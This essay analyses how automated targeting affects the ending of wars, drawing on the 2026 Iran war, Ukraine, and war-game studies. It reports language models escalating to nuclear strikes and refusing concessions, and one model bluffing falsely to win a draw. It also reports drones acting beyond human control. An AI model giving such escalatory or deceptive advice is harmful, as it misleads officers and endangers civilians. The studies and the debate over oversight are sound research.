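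Hormuz gave Iran leverage that a campaign against thirteen thousand targets could not remove. American forces destroyed most of Iran's regular navy, but the IRGC kept small boats and minelayers, and a few attacks on tankers were enough to frighten off the rest. Brent crude, the main international oil price, rose from $72 the day before the war to $118 at the end of March. It was back at $72 on 1 July, two weeks after the memorandum, and near $108 on 10 September. Ozcelik, in *Dr Burcu Ozcelik Reacts to the Deal between the US and Iran*, written for RUSI, concluded that Iran had come out of the fighting much weaker militarily but still able to do damage at sea.

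The bombing also left both governments with reasons for confidence, since each could find evidence that the other was running out of weapons first. Officials familiar with American intelligence told reporters in May that Iran still had about 70 percent of its missiles and as much as 75 percent of its mobile launchers. In September Trump wrote that the United States had "virtually unlimited" medium- and high-grade ammunition, while a Pentagon assessment that month described shortfalls in strategic stocks. The Congressional Research Service listed five possible directions for the war, including a low-level conflict that could persist for as long as each side thought it could outlast the other.

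High fuel prices before an American election gave Trump a reason to settle, but they also gave Iran a reason to hold out until voters had punished him. Congress had the power to end the war but did not use it. By the spring, the House and Senate had rejected nine measures to end it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Iran Ceasefire and Negotiations* (2026). The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the military operations had cost $38 billion by August.

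Lebanon mattered most in April and June. The memorandum declared an end to fighting in Lebanon, but Israel was not a party to it, and Israeli operations in the south of the country continued into September. Iran could cite these operations whenever it wanted a reason to close the strait. Washington would have faced this obstacle at any targeting tempo, because it came from an ally with its own aims.

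### Russia and Ukraine

Of the four wars, Ukraine's has the most automation in the widest use. Ukrainian forces share drone video and reports on a digital map called Delta, and software assigns targets to nearby guns. In 2024 Ukraine's defence ministry said an AI system called Avengers was detecting 12,000 pieces of Russian equipment a week. Kateryna Bondar reported in a 2025 study for CSIS that drones that steer themselves over the last stretch hit their targets 70 to 80 percent of the time, compared with 10 to 20 percent for drones that a pilot guided all the way. Russia has built similar drones. Much of this evidence comes from officials and manufacturers, who have reason to promote these weapons, but the weapons have clearly spread.

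Twelve thousand equipment detections a week is about 1,700 a day, several times the American strike rate in Iran. Many of the detections are repeats, and nobody has published how many led to a strike.

This speed has not produced a quick victory for either side, and it may have made one harder. Drones watch a strip several miles deep on both sides of the front, so troops and vehicles that gather for an attack come under fire before they get there. Russia attacked throughout 2025 and took less than one percent of Ukraine's territory. When both sides target quickly, neither may be able to take enough ground to make its advantage obvious. Min found that Korean War negotiators were most stubborn when neither side had an obvious advantage.

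The war's length has other strong explanations. In June 2024 President Putin demanded that Ukraine leave four regions, including land that Russian troops had never taken, and give up joining NATO. Ukraine fears that Russia would use a ceasefire to rebuild its army and attack again, and it points to the agreements of 1994 and 2014–15 that did not protect it. Faster fighting does little to solve this commitment problem.

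Russia and Ukraine came closest to a settlement in Istanbul in March and April 2022, before drones dominated the front. Samuel Charap and Sergey Radchenko studied the draft agreements for *The Talks That Could Have Ended the War in Ukraine* (2024). They attribute the failure partly to Western reluctance to guarantee Ukraine's security and partly to Ukraine's growing confidence after Russia's retreat from Kyiv. The drafts also put off the question of territory. None of these reasons involves automated targeting.

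Later attempts at partial limits did badly. In March 2025 Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire, but Putin attached conditions, such as a halt to Ukrainian mobilisation. The two sides then agreed to spare each other's energy infrastructure for 30 days, and each soon accused the other of dozens of violations. Targeting software can easily exclude one category of target, so the problem was the two sides' willingness to keep the agreement.

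A surprise strike did not always stop talks. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine used drones hidden in lorries to attack bombers at air bases deep inside Russia, after a year and a half of preparation. The next day Ukrainian and Russian delegations met in Istanbul as planned and agreed to exchange prisoners and thousands of bodies. In 1966 North Vietnam had broken off a diplomatic contact after strikes near Hanoi. The Istanbul talks were easier to keep going because both governments wanted their prisoners back and neither expected the meeting to end the war.

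### What four cases can show

Ranking the four wars by how much automation they involved gives roughly the same order as ranking them by how long they lasted. The India-Pakistan conflict comes first in both rankings and the war in Ukraine comes last. Two unrelated rankings of four items would match exactly one time in 24, so the match looks impressive.

This comparison proves very little, partly because a long war gives armies time to automate. Ukraine and Russia built most of their drone forces after the invasion, in response to a war that was already long. A government's aims also affect both how many targets it strikes and how long it fights. A government that wants to punish an enemy needs few targets and can stop early, while one that wants to disarm or conquer the enemy needs many targets and a lot of time. India opened with nine targets and the United States with a thousand because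 their governments had different aims.

The choice of wars also matters, because anyone who picks cases after seeing how they ended can choose which pattern appears. In 2020 Azerbaijan used Turkish and Israeli drones to destroy Armenian armour and air defences in Nagorno-Karabakh, and the war ended after 44 days in a ceasefire that gave Azerbaijan large territories. Replacing Ukraine with that war would suggest that automation goes with decisive results, although Azerbaijan also had troops who could take the ground its drones had cleared. Adding Gaza would shift the pattern back toward indecisive results.

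Trump ended an American campaign of 220 targets a day on 7 April 2026, and Israeli jets turned back on 24 June 2025, so a fast campaign can be stopped once it is running. The same wars show that striking fast does not guarantee a settlement. Four cases can't show how often either outcome happens, or how long the 2026 war would have lasted if the United States had struck 50 targets a day instead of several hundred.

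The order of events within a war is a better guide than a comparison between wars. In Iran, the attacker's tempo peaked in the first days, and the agreements came later, one under a threat of much worse bombing and the other after ten weeks of relative quiet. Each side of the argument about speed can cite one of these agreements. Settling the argument would require records that the governments have not released, such as those showing what Iran's leaders knew on the afternoon of 7 April and whether they were reacting to the strikes they had already suffered or to the possible loss of the power plants they still had.

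## What war games and simulations show

Researchers can replay an invented crisis many times and change one thing between runs, but they can't rerun the 2026 Iran war at a different pace, such as 50 strikes a day. Some have used human players. Since about 2024, most have used language models to play governments or advise them.

### RAND's "thinking machines"

RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, describes a war game set in a future conflict in East Asia. Human players commanded crewed and unmanned forces and could choose how much their systems did without human approval. The speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation.

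Players also changed the autonomy settings to signal resolve, but a commander who switches to automatic fire to look determined also removes the delay in which the other side might have backed down. Wong and colleagues expect machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially de-escalatory ones, but the game did not measure this.

The game was exploratory and was played only once, with no slower version of the same crisis for comparison. It shows that speed can cause escalation but not how often it does. It also concerned systems that act on their own, so it is more relevant to the wars Scharre worries about than to a campaign like the American one in Iran, where people approved the strikes.

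### Language models as governments

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had copies of one model play eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. Each country chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, from three starting points (a neutral situation, an invasion and a cyberattack), with ten runs of each. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) reports that all five models escalated at first and none de-escalated over the course of a simulation.

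Peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones, as *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out, and violent or nuclear actions were rare but heavily weighted in the scoring. A nuclear attack added 60 points to a country's escalation score, while starting peace negotiations subtracted 2, so a country would have to start negotiations 30 times to offset one attack.

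Elbaum and Panter tested how much the escalation depended on the way people set the models up. They reran the neutral scenario with Mistral-7B, a small model they expected to escalate easily because it had little safety training. With the original settings, the average escalation score was 6.37. Making the model's output less random cut the score to 3.33. Telling the model to write down its thoughts about de-escalation before acting cut it to 2.76 and eliminated nuclear attacks, of which there had been about six in ten runs without that instruction. Giving the model a summary of research on escalation barely helped.

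The paper concludes that calls to restrict such models in national security work are premature. Its evidence is ten runs per setting of one small model, and the average escalation score rose over the 14 days even with the best instruction. An officer in a hurry could also leave the instruction out.

### Payne's nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, a strategy scholar at King's College London, ran longer games with newer models. In a tournament of 21 games and 329 turns, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from that intention, without seeing the other's choice. The 30 possible actions were adapted from Kahn's escalation ladder.

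Eight of the actions available to the models were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender, and one of them included proposing a ceasefire. No model chose any of the eight, even when it was losing. Models sometimes reduced the violence, but the mildest action they took was "Return to Start Line", which sends all forces back to their pre-crisis positions. They chose it 45 times, or 6.9 percent of the time. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games.

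Payne suggests that training may make models unable to give in, or that they reason as if any concession would be disastrous for their reputation. The rules of the game offer a simpler explanation. Each turn, the side that chose the more forceful action gained territory in proportion to the difference in force. A game could end with a decisive territorial win, a surrender, mutual destruction or the last turn, but not with an agreement. Proposing a ceasefire would therefore usually lose a player territory and could not end the war.

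Nine games had no deadline apart from a limit of 40 turns, and twelve had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns. The table shows how deadlines affected each model. Actions are scored from −95 (complete surrender) to 1,000 (strategic nuclear war), and the wins exclude games a model played against itself.

| Model | Average action, no deadline | Average action, deadline | Wins, no deadline | Wins, deadline |
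|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 187 | 198 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 78 | 200 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 183 | 180 | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

Deadlines changed the behaviour of one of three models. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in about one in six games without a deadline and in every game with one. It wrote that "there is no future turn to recover" before a nuclear strike on the last turn of one game.

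However, the games with deadlines also had different stories from those without. Players with a deadline might read that the enemy was about to launch a nuclear first strike, or that defeat would mean prison or death for their leaders. The stories without deadlines were about wavering allies and rising powers. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story.

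The deadlines also limited the number of turns, not the time for each decision. A fast air campaign has no fixed last day, but it gives leaders less time between waves of strikes. So the tournament is evidence more about leaders who are running out of chances to act, such as a president facing an election, than about leaders who can't keep up with the pace of strikes.

### Games where players could talk

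*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) describes a simpler experiment that changed one feature at a time. In each round, two copies of a model chose whether to attack or do nothing. The best outcome for a player was attacking a peaceful opponent, and the worst was being attacked while peaceful. The game ended as soon as either player attacked, or after ten rounds. Chupilkin ran 20 games for each combination of four models and four versions of the game, 320 in all.

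| Version | Games that ended in war |
|---|---|
| Two players who don't know how long the game will last | 65% |
| Three players | 81% |
| Two players who know that there are ten rounds | 100% |
| Two players who can send each other messages | 42.5% |

War broke out in the first round in 60 of the 80 games, even though players knew the game would end after ten rounds and could have waited to attack in the last one. If both sides expect an attack in the final round, neither gains from restraint in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round.

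When players could send messages, first-round wars fell from 51 to 33 out of 80 games, even though players couldn't read a message until the round after it was sent. Knowing that they could talk later seems to have been enough to make some players hold back. If that also holds for governments, a working channel might help even before anyone uses it. But the game can only show how wars start, because an attack ends it.

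*Age of LLM* (Ricci, 2026) let players stop a war. Fifteen models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, played 54 matches on a small board, each trying to destroy its opponent's base with tanks or a nuclear bomb. They could send messages, propose a ceasefire or a permanent peace, and issue ultimatums.

| Proposal | Made | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Three-turn ceasefire | 46 | 3 |
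| Peace, which ended the match as a draw | 14 | 1 |
| Ultimatum to surrender | 59 | 3 |

The scoring gave the models little reason to make peace. A win earned 3 points, a draw 1 point for each side and a loss nothing. A player therefore did better to refuse peace unless its chance of winning was below one in three. Two players who fought to the finish shared 3 points, while two who made peace shared only 2, so there was usually no bargaining range.

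The ceasefires had a built-in commitment problem. They stopped ordinary attacks for three turns, but each side could keep preparing its nuclear bomb and could even launch it, with an extra penalty. Accepting a ceasefire therefore gave the opponent three turns to prepare without ordinary attacks, much as a pause in an air campaign lets both sides repair and restock.

The only peace came from a bluff. DeepSeek V4 Pro told GLM 5.2 that it had the 25 units of uranium needed for a bomb, but it had only 24. GLM 5.2, which had 11, accepted a draw. Ricci warns that the sample is small and unbalanced, with 3 to 15 matches per model.

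### How much the set-up matters

Payne and two studies from August 2026 all tested GPT-5.2, so their results can show how much the same model's behaviour changes from test to test. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models what a state should do in 151 scenarios written by experts, 76 of them about escalation. It varied the state and the wording and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) gave nine models the last move of a board game in which only their side had nuclear weapons and launching them guaranteed a win.

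| Test | How often GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|
| One question with five possible answers (Jensen and colleagues) | Under 2% of answers |
| Crisis game with no deadline (Payne) | At least once in about 1 game in 6 |
| Crisis game with a deadline (Payne) | At least once in every game |
| Last move against an enemy that can't retaliate, in English (Touchent) | All 90 runs |

The rows count different things, and a long game gives a model more chances to use a weapon than a single question does. Still, the results range from almost never to always, so one test is not enough to judge how ready a model is to escalate.

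Models' choices can also change with small differences in wording, or between runs of the same question. In the version of Touchent's game where its side was already winning easily, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of runs in English and in none in Japanese. Telling it to do all its reasoning in English raised the English figure to 93 percent. Jensen and colleagues found that all five answers to the same escalation question agreed only 43 percent of the time. In 24 percent of cases, the model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something milder in others.

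The options a game offers also affect what models choose. Jensen and colleagues added "none of the above" to a sample of questions. On arms control, where the original choice was to cooperate or not, models chose the new option in 14 of 24 answers and each time proposed cooperation with conditions. Models that never offer a deal in a game may have had no useful deal to choose.

### What this evidence can bear on

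Simulations with language models are direct evidence only of the advice such models give. Military staffs already use language models to query targeting data, so an officer might also ask one whether to extend a campaign or accept a pause. The answer could depend on chance and on how the question is worded, and the officer could not tell this from a single reply.

War games played by AI models are much weaker evidence about governments. A model doesn't lose office or go to prison if it settles on bad terms, and it has no public to persuade. Models have also been trained on Cold War books by Kahn, Schelling and others, so when a model climbs the escalation ladder step by step or tries to look unpredictable, it may be repeating the theory instead of confirming it. Payne replies that the three models behaved very differently in the same setting, so their training on that history can't have determined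 their choices. That is a fair point about their differences, but the behavior they shared still isn't independent evidence for the theory.

None of the experiments varied targeting tempo. In a turn-based game, both sides act equally often, and each can think about its move for as long as the software allows. In Ricci's matches, one model averaged 7 seconds a turn and another 11 minutes, and the game paused while each decided. In a real war, strikes continue while a government debates its response.

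The closest design comes from research on negotiation. *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026) has two models bargain under a time limit over a contract with several issues. Some learn the limit only at the start, while others also learn at every turn how much time remains, so only their awareness of time differs. The models can reach a deal, but the experiment does not include military strikes.

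### A direct test

A direct test would run the same crisis game at two strike rates, with the same delay on messages. Two sides would dispute a prize worth 100. The organisers would set the odds and costs so that there was a bargaining range, meaning splits that both sides would prefer to fighting, such as those giving A between 65 and 75 in the earlier example. The lack of an acceptable deal could then not explain a failure to settle. Each side would know its own strength but not the other's, and sending a message and getting an answer would take 72 hours of game time. Strikes would continue until a side ordered a halt.

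Comparing 50 strikes a day with 500 in a war game is not enough to isolate the effect of tempo, because the faster side also does ten times the damage by any given date. If its wars ended sooner, the damage might be the reason. Two more versions of the game would help separate the effects of tempo and damage.

| Version | Strikes a day | Damage per strike | Message and answer | Strikes per exchange |
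|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 50 | Normal | 72 hours | 150 |
| Fast | 500 | Normal | 72 hours | 1,500 |
| Fast, light strikes | 500 | One-tenth | 72 hours | 1,500 |
| Fast, quick messages | 500 | Normal | 7.2 hours | 150 |

Players would get the same number of real minutes for each game day in every version, so those in the fast versions would have less time to consider each strike. The organisers would record how many game days passed before a ceasefire, how the sides divided the prize, and whether the ceasefire held for another 30 days. They would have to include unfinished wars in the results. Averaging only the finished wars could make a version seem to end wars quickly when most of its wars were still going at the end of the game.

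If 60 percent of slow wars and 40 percent of fast ones reached a ceasefire in time, the test would need about 95 games of each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. With three people on a side, the two versions together would take more than 1,100 players. Payne ran nine games without a deadline and twelve with one, enough to reliably detect only a difference of about 60 percentage points.

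Language models could play the hundreds of games cheaply, in several wordings and with the options in random order. Officers and diplomats could then play a few dozen, which would be too few to measure the effect precisely but could show whether people tend to choose very differently from the models.

The explanations for how tempo matters predict different results. If wars last because the sides disagree about their strength, and strikes settle the disagreement, the fast version should end sooner than the slow one. The version with light strikes should also end sooner, as long as each light strike reveals as much as a normal one. If damage is what persuades governments, the light strikes should make no difference. If strikes make signals harder to notice, both fast versions should take longer to reach a ceasefire with 72-hour messages than with quick ones. The organisers could also add a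 commitment problem by using a prize that makes its holder stronger in the next war, in which case faster strikes should help much less.

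## Ways to slow a fast campaign and make it stop on order

Governments can limit the pace of their own campaigns without waiting for better experiments. They have used most of the proposed safeguards in some form, usually before AI was involved. All of them have military disadvantages.

| Safeguard | Has anyone used it? |
|---|---|
| Pauses tied to talks | Yes, for example NATO in Bosnia in 1995 |
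| Approvals that expire | Yes, for daily flying orders and for whole wars, but for target categories it is mostly a proposal |
| A leader's sign-off for set kinds of target | Yes, for example the United States in Iraq in 2003 |
| Time and area limits on autonomous weapons | Yes, in treaties on mines and in Pentagon policy |
| Direct military lines | Yes, for example the United States and Russia in Syria |
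| Automatic halts | Only proposed |

### The school in Minab

The strike on a primary school in Minab, southern Iran, on 28 February 2026 is the best evidence for the value of allowing time to check targets. A UN fact-finding mission said two American cruise missiles hit the school and killed 157 people, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media put the toll at 182.

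The school had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard base and still shared a walled compound with it. A Washington Post analysis in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found that builders added separate entrances between mid-2015 and early 2016, and that a play area was visible in satellite images by 2017. An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them, but in a system that didn't feed the main military intelligence database, according to American reports relayed by the Chinese broadcaster CCTV.

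Albergotti (2026) argued in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that the software was not at fault. His sources said the compound had probably been on a list that people built over decades. Reviewers normally recheck such targets 24 to 48 hours before a strike, and can ask for a computer comparison of old and new images if something seems wrong. An internet search could have revealed the school.

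Later reports gave AI a larger role in the Minab school strike. Pentagon investigators listed excessive reliance on it among the causes, along with intelligence failures and old images. Bloomberg's sources said that Maven's recommended targets for the first day included the site, which military records still labelled as a Guard facility. Some CENTCOM staff had expected Maven to flag outdated data. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the data or for finding flaws in it. But CNN's sources said that the Pentagon's target-development platform warned users to recheck old intelligence, and that officials ignored the warnings for "expediency" (The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026)).

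In all these accounts, the data was old, but they differ on who or what should have caught the error. The Pentagon has not published the findings, which reached CENTCOM in April, according to a CNN report carried by KEYT.

A shortage of time can't explain the failure by itself. If checking a site takes an analyst an hour, 25 analysts could have checked all 1,000 of the first day's targets in a 40-hour week, and the planners had months. Crootof (2026) points out in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* that American forces also hit a hospital in Afghanistan in 2015 and killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021. Neither strike was part of a campaign at this pace. But Maven had cut work on target lists from hours to minutes, which left less time for anyone to become suspicious. Specialists in civilian harm never assessed the site, and Bloomberg linked their absence to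 staff cuts.

The check also has to use fresh information. A bill described in Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) would require commanders, for five years, to verify AI-generated targets against a non-AI source. In Minab, the faulty source was an old human-made record, so a commander could have followed that rule and still struck the school. Requiring a recent image of every fixed site would have been much more likely to prevent the strike.

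### Which decisions stay human

Oliverio reported that witnesses at a congressional hearing in Washington on 16 September 2026 said human approval might not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions. One reason, according to Modern War Institute's *Designing Lethal Decisions*, is that human oversight can catch errors in routine work, where mistakes are visible and officials can revisit a decision, but works less well in a crisis.

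Dan Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, accepts that Western militaries can't keep their present form of oversight at machine speed, and argues that they should redesign it. He wants allied governments to agree which judgments stay human before they fully integrate AI software, and to use the same technology to improve oversight.

Summers starts from British doctrine, in which a legal adviser considers whether a strike would be lawful and a policy adviser whether it would be wise. A lawful strike can still anger a country whose support a settlement needs, or divide a coalition. No fixed rule determines whether a strike is wise, so the policy adviser's judgment is harder to automate than the legal adviser's.

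In 1945 the American secretary of war, Henry Stimson, removed Kyoto, Japan's former capital, from the list of targets for the atomic bomb, partly because destroying it might leave the Japanese too bitter to reconcile with the United States after the war. Stimson had only a handful of cities to consider. A policy adviser can't give this kind of thought to each of 500 strikes a day, but could give it to ten if software picked out the 2 percent that were near embassies, religious sites or the homes of negotiators. At three minutes each, reviewing those ten would take half an hour a day.

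Requiring a leader's sign-off doesn't guarantee a real decision. In 2003 American commanders in Iraq needed approval from the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, for any air strike that they expected to kill more than 30 civilians. They proposed more than 50 such strikes and he approved them all, as Michael Gordon reported in the New York Times that July. The rule may still have deterred commanders from proposing others. Waiting for sign-off is a bigger problem when the target is mobile, because a launcher can move before a minister approves the strike.

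### Approvals that expire

American orders for planned flights cover 24 hours, so staff have to write new ones every day. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 similarly gives a president 60 days to end a military operation that Congress hasn't authorised, plus up to 30 more to withdraw. Governments could also put an end date on approvals for categories of target. Permission to strike air defences, for example, could lapse after a week unless a minister renewed it.

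A time limit restrains a fast campaign less than a slow one. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in Iran in the 39 days before the April ceasefire, well within the 60-day limit. If their approval had instead expired after every 1,000 targets, it would have run out 13 times.

Renewal can become a formality, and lawyers can find ways around a deadline. In 2011 the Obama administration continued its operations in Libya past the War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit by arguing that they did not amount to "hostilities".

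Expiry also limits how long a unit that has lost contact can keep firing. For example, if headquarters renews approvals daily and each lasts three days, a unit loses permission to fire after missing three renewals in a row.

| Approval lasts | Units without permission if each has a 90% chance of contact | Units without permission if jamming cuts the chance to 50% | Longest time a cut-off unit could keep firing after a ceasefire |
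|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 10% | 50% | 1 day |
| 2 days | 1% | 25% | 2 days |
| 3 days | 0.1% | 12.5% | 3 days |

An enemy that knew approvals expired quickly would have a strong reason to jam communications. The United States could have accepted one-day approvals in its campaign over Iran. Under the same rule, Iran, whose command posts were under attack, would have lost much of its ability to shoot back, so a weaker state is unlikely to adopt one.

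### Pauses tied to talks

NATO suspended its bombing of the Bosnian Serbs on 1 September 1995, two days after the campaign began, while a UN general negotiated with their commander, Ratko Mladić. NATO found his reply unsatisfactory and resumed bombing on 5 September. On 14 September, after Serb leaders agreed to pull their heavy weapons back from Sarajevo, NATO stopped for 72 hours. It extended the pause for another 72 hours while it checked the withdrawal, and ended the campaign on 20 September. Croatian and Bosnian troops were also taking land from the Serbs, so the pauses don't fully explain the outcome.

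Each of the later pauses had a fixed length and a condition that NATO could check. These limits reduce the risk that an enemy will ask for talks only to gain time for repairs. They don't remove the military disadvantage of pausing, and some governments also fear that they won't have the political support to start bombing again.

Pauses also fail if the officers who plan strikes don't know about the diplomatic contact, as in December 1966. Someone with access to both the strike plans and the diplomacy would have to schedule the pauses. That is easier for a mediator's visit announced in advance than for a secret channel.

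### Directive 3000.09 and limits on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The revised version says that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". An autonomous weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area that its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask for new instructions. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), trained operators must also be able to understand the weapon's controls easily. Most new autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. Systems such as Aegis that defend ships and bases against sudden attacks don't need this review.

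Limits of this kind are much older than AI. A 1907 Hague convention banned drifting contact mines unless they became harmless within an hour of leaving their user's control. A 1996 protocol requires at least 90 percent of anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery to destroy themselves within 30 days.

An enemy who knows a weapon's limits can wait until its time runs out or stay outside its area. The weapon must also track its own position, which is difficult under jamming. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, describes a US Navy test in which a drone capsized a tugboat after three minutes out of human control (Hehir, 2026, in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*). Vision of Humanity relays a report that seven Russian drones broke away from their planned mission in May 2025, circled, and then attacked vehicles and civilians together.

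Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) complain that the directive never defines "appropriate levels" of judgment. The deputy defence secretary can waive most of the senior review "in cases of urgent military need", and Breaking Defense reported after the 2023 revision that no weapon was known to have needed the review. The executive branch can also rewrite the policy without Congress. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*.

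The directive also has little effect on the pace of a campaign like the one in Iran, because it governs weapons, and Maven is software that recommends targets to people. CSIS argues for treating a software-driven kill chain itself as a weapon system. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* recommends a smaller update.

Congress is considering putting some of this into law. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft that would make the requirement for human judgment a legal duty, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. A proposed House amendment would require the Pentagon to report whether AI tools made errors or chose targets without human confirmation (House Rules Committee (2026)). Such reporting would need better records, since the military told Airwars that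 it couldn't determine whether particular strikes had relied on machine learning.

### Direct lines

In October 2015 American and Russian officers set up a telephone line to keep their forces apart in Syria. On 7 February 2018 several hundred pro-government fighters, including Russian mercenaries from the Wagner group, gathered near an American position in eastern Syria. American officers called the Russians, who said the fighters weren't theirs. American aircraft and artillery then attacked for about three hours. Estimates of the dead range from dozens to a few hundred.

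The information the Americans got over the line was wrong or dishonest, but Moscow still learned from the call what was about to happen, and the two armies didn't fight each other. A line can also fail because nobody picks up, as when China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

Direct lines between opposing militaries have almost no military drawback, apart from what a caller reveals. They help most when the officers at each end can order their own forces to stop, as the Indian and Pakistani officers could in May 2025.

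### Automatic halts

A military could program its strikes to halt automatically, much as American stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall sharply. The exchanges stop trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7 percent in a day, and close for the day if it falls 20 percent. They used the 15-minute halt four times in March 2020. Strikes might stop after a hit on an embassy, after a set number of civilian deaths, or when headquarters loses contact. No military is known to have adopted this for a whole campaign.

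If such a rule had halted American strikes after Minab, staff could have searched the rest of the list for other records that nobody had updated. But the halt would have been dangerous, because Iran would have had hours to move and fire missiles on the first day of the war. A narrower rule could have stopped only strikes on fixed sites with old records and let strikes on launchers continue.

A halt with a known trigger invites manipulation. An enemy could put civilians in danger or stage an incident to stop the bombing. Either side might also rush to strike before the halt begins. Something similar happened in China's stock market in January 2016, when a new circuit breaker closed the market twice in four days and regulators then dropped it. Many investors seem to have sold early because they feared they soon wouldn't be able to.

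An automatic halt would also stop only one side's forces, and the other side might keep firing.

### What a ceasefire demands of automated forces

American and British negotiators signed a treaty to end the War of 1812 on 24 December 1814. Fifteen days later, before the news had crossed the Atlantic, a British army attacked New Orleans and lost about 2,000 men. The war was still legally under way, because the treaty stopped the fighting only once both governments had ratified it, which happened in February. Because news travelled slowly, the negotiators gave warships between 12 and 120 days after ratification to stop capturing enemy vessels, depending on how far away they were.

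The last fight of the War of 1812 took place after the peace treaty had taken effect. On 30 June 1815 the American warship *Peacock* met the *Nautilus*, a British East India Company brig, near Java. The brig's commander said that their countries were at peace, but the American captain suspected a trick. When the brig refused to lower its flag, he opened fire, killing several of its crew. A missile crew that hears about a ceasefire from a stranger also can't tell whether the news is true, so the order must come with proof, such as a code, that the crew's own commanders sent it.

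Weapons already in flight are a separate problem, because operators can redirect some cruise missiles and drones but not ballistic missiles. A drone flying at 185 kilometres an hour takes more than five hours to cover 1,000 kilometres, so one without a radio link could land long after a ceasefire that began 85 minutes after both sides agreed to it. Delaying the ceasefire would give both sides more time for last strikes. An early deadline for the last launch and a later one for the last impact would work better. Each side could then tell the other what was still in the air.

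Both sides would also have to switch weapons that fire on their own to manual control along a new ceasefire line, where soldiers often fire warning shots. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) warn in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* that an AI system patrolling a border could mistake such shots for an attack and return fire.

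### Lebanon after November 2024

The ceasefire between Israel and Hezbollah that began on 27 November 2024 failed for a different reason. Israeli strikes continued throughout the following year. UNIFIL, the UN peacekeeping force, counted about 7,500 violations of Lebanese airspace and 2,500 on the ground, and Lebanon's health ministry reported more than 300 deaths. Full-scale fighting had returned by the spring of 2026.

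Nothing suggests that Israeli units missed an order to stop. Israel said it was preventing Hezbollah from rearming. The agreement preserved each side's right to defend itself but did not specify who would judge when that right applied. A US-led committee received complaints, but Israel acted on its own judgment.

Israeli drones kept watching southern Lebanon during the ceasefire, and whenever they found what looked like rebuilding, Israel had a new target. Software that finds more such sites gives a government more reasons to strike during a ceasefire. The parties therefore need to agree on what each may watch and how long each must give the other side or a monitor to act on a complaint before striking.

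### Telling an accident from a breach

On 3 May 2020, North Korean machine-gun fire hit a South Korean guard post in the demilitarised zone. South Korean troops returned fire 32 minutes later. The American-led UN Command found that both sides had broken the armistice, but it couldn't determine whether the first shots were accidental. North Korea didn't take part in the inquiry.

If experts can't tell weeks later whether a launch after a ceasefire was late or deliberate, a government can't expect to tell in minutes. The two sides can instead agree in advance how to treat doubtful cases. A single missile from one district within the first 48 hours might lead to a telephone call and a demand for an explanation, while a salvo from several places would count as a breach. A dishonest government could exploit this rule by deliberately firing a single missile. The launches that followed the Iranian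 ceasefire of April 2026 were probably a mixture of late and deliberate ones, which are hard to separate under any rule.

### Using AI to watch a ceasefire

Software that finds missile launchers for a targeting staff could also check that the launchers stay in their depots during a ceasefire. Israel and Egypt used ground sensors to monitor the peace between them after the 1973 war. They let American civilians run the sensors at the Giddi and Mitla passes in Sinai from 1976 until January 1980, when Israel withdrew from that part of Sinai under the 1979 peace treaty. The Americans reported what they detected to both governments, so neither had to trust the other's account.

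Detecting violations has a poorer record on its own. Monitors from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, using cameras and drones, recorded about 400,000 ceasefire violations in eastern Ukraine in 2017. The fighting continued, because knowing about the violations didn't give either side a reason to stop.

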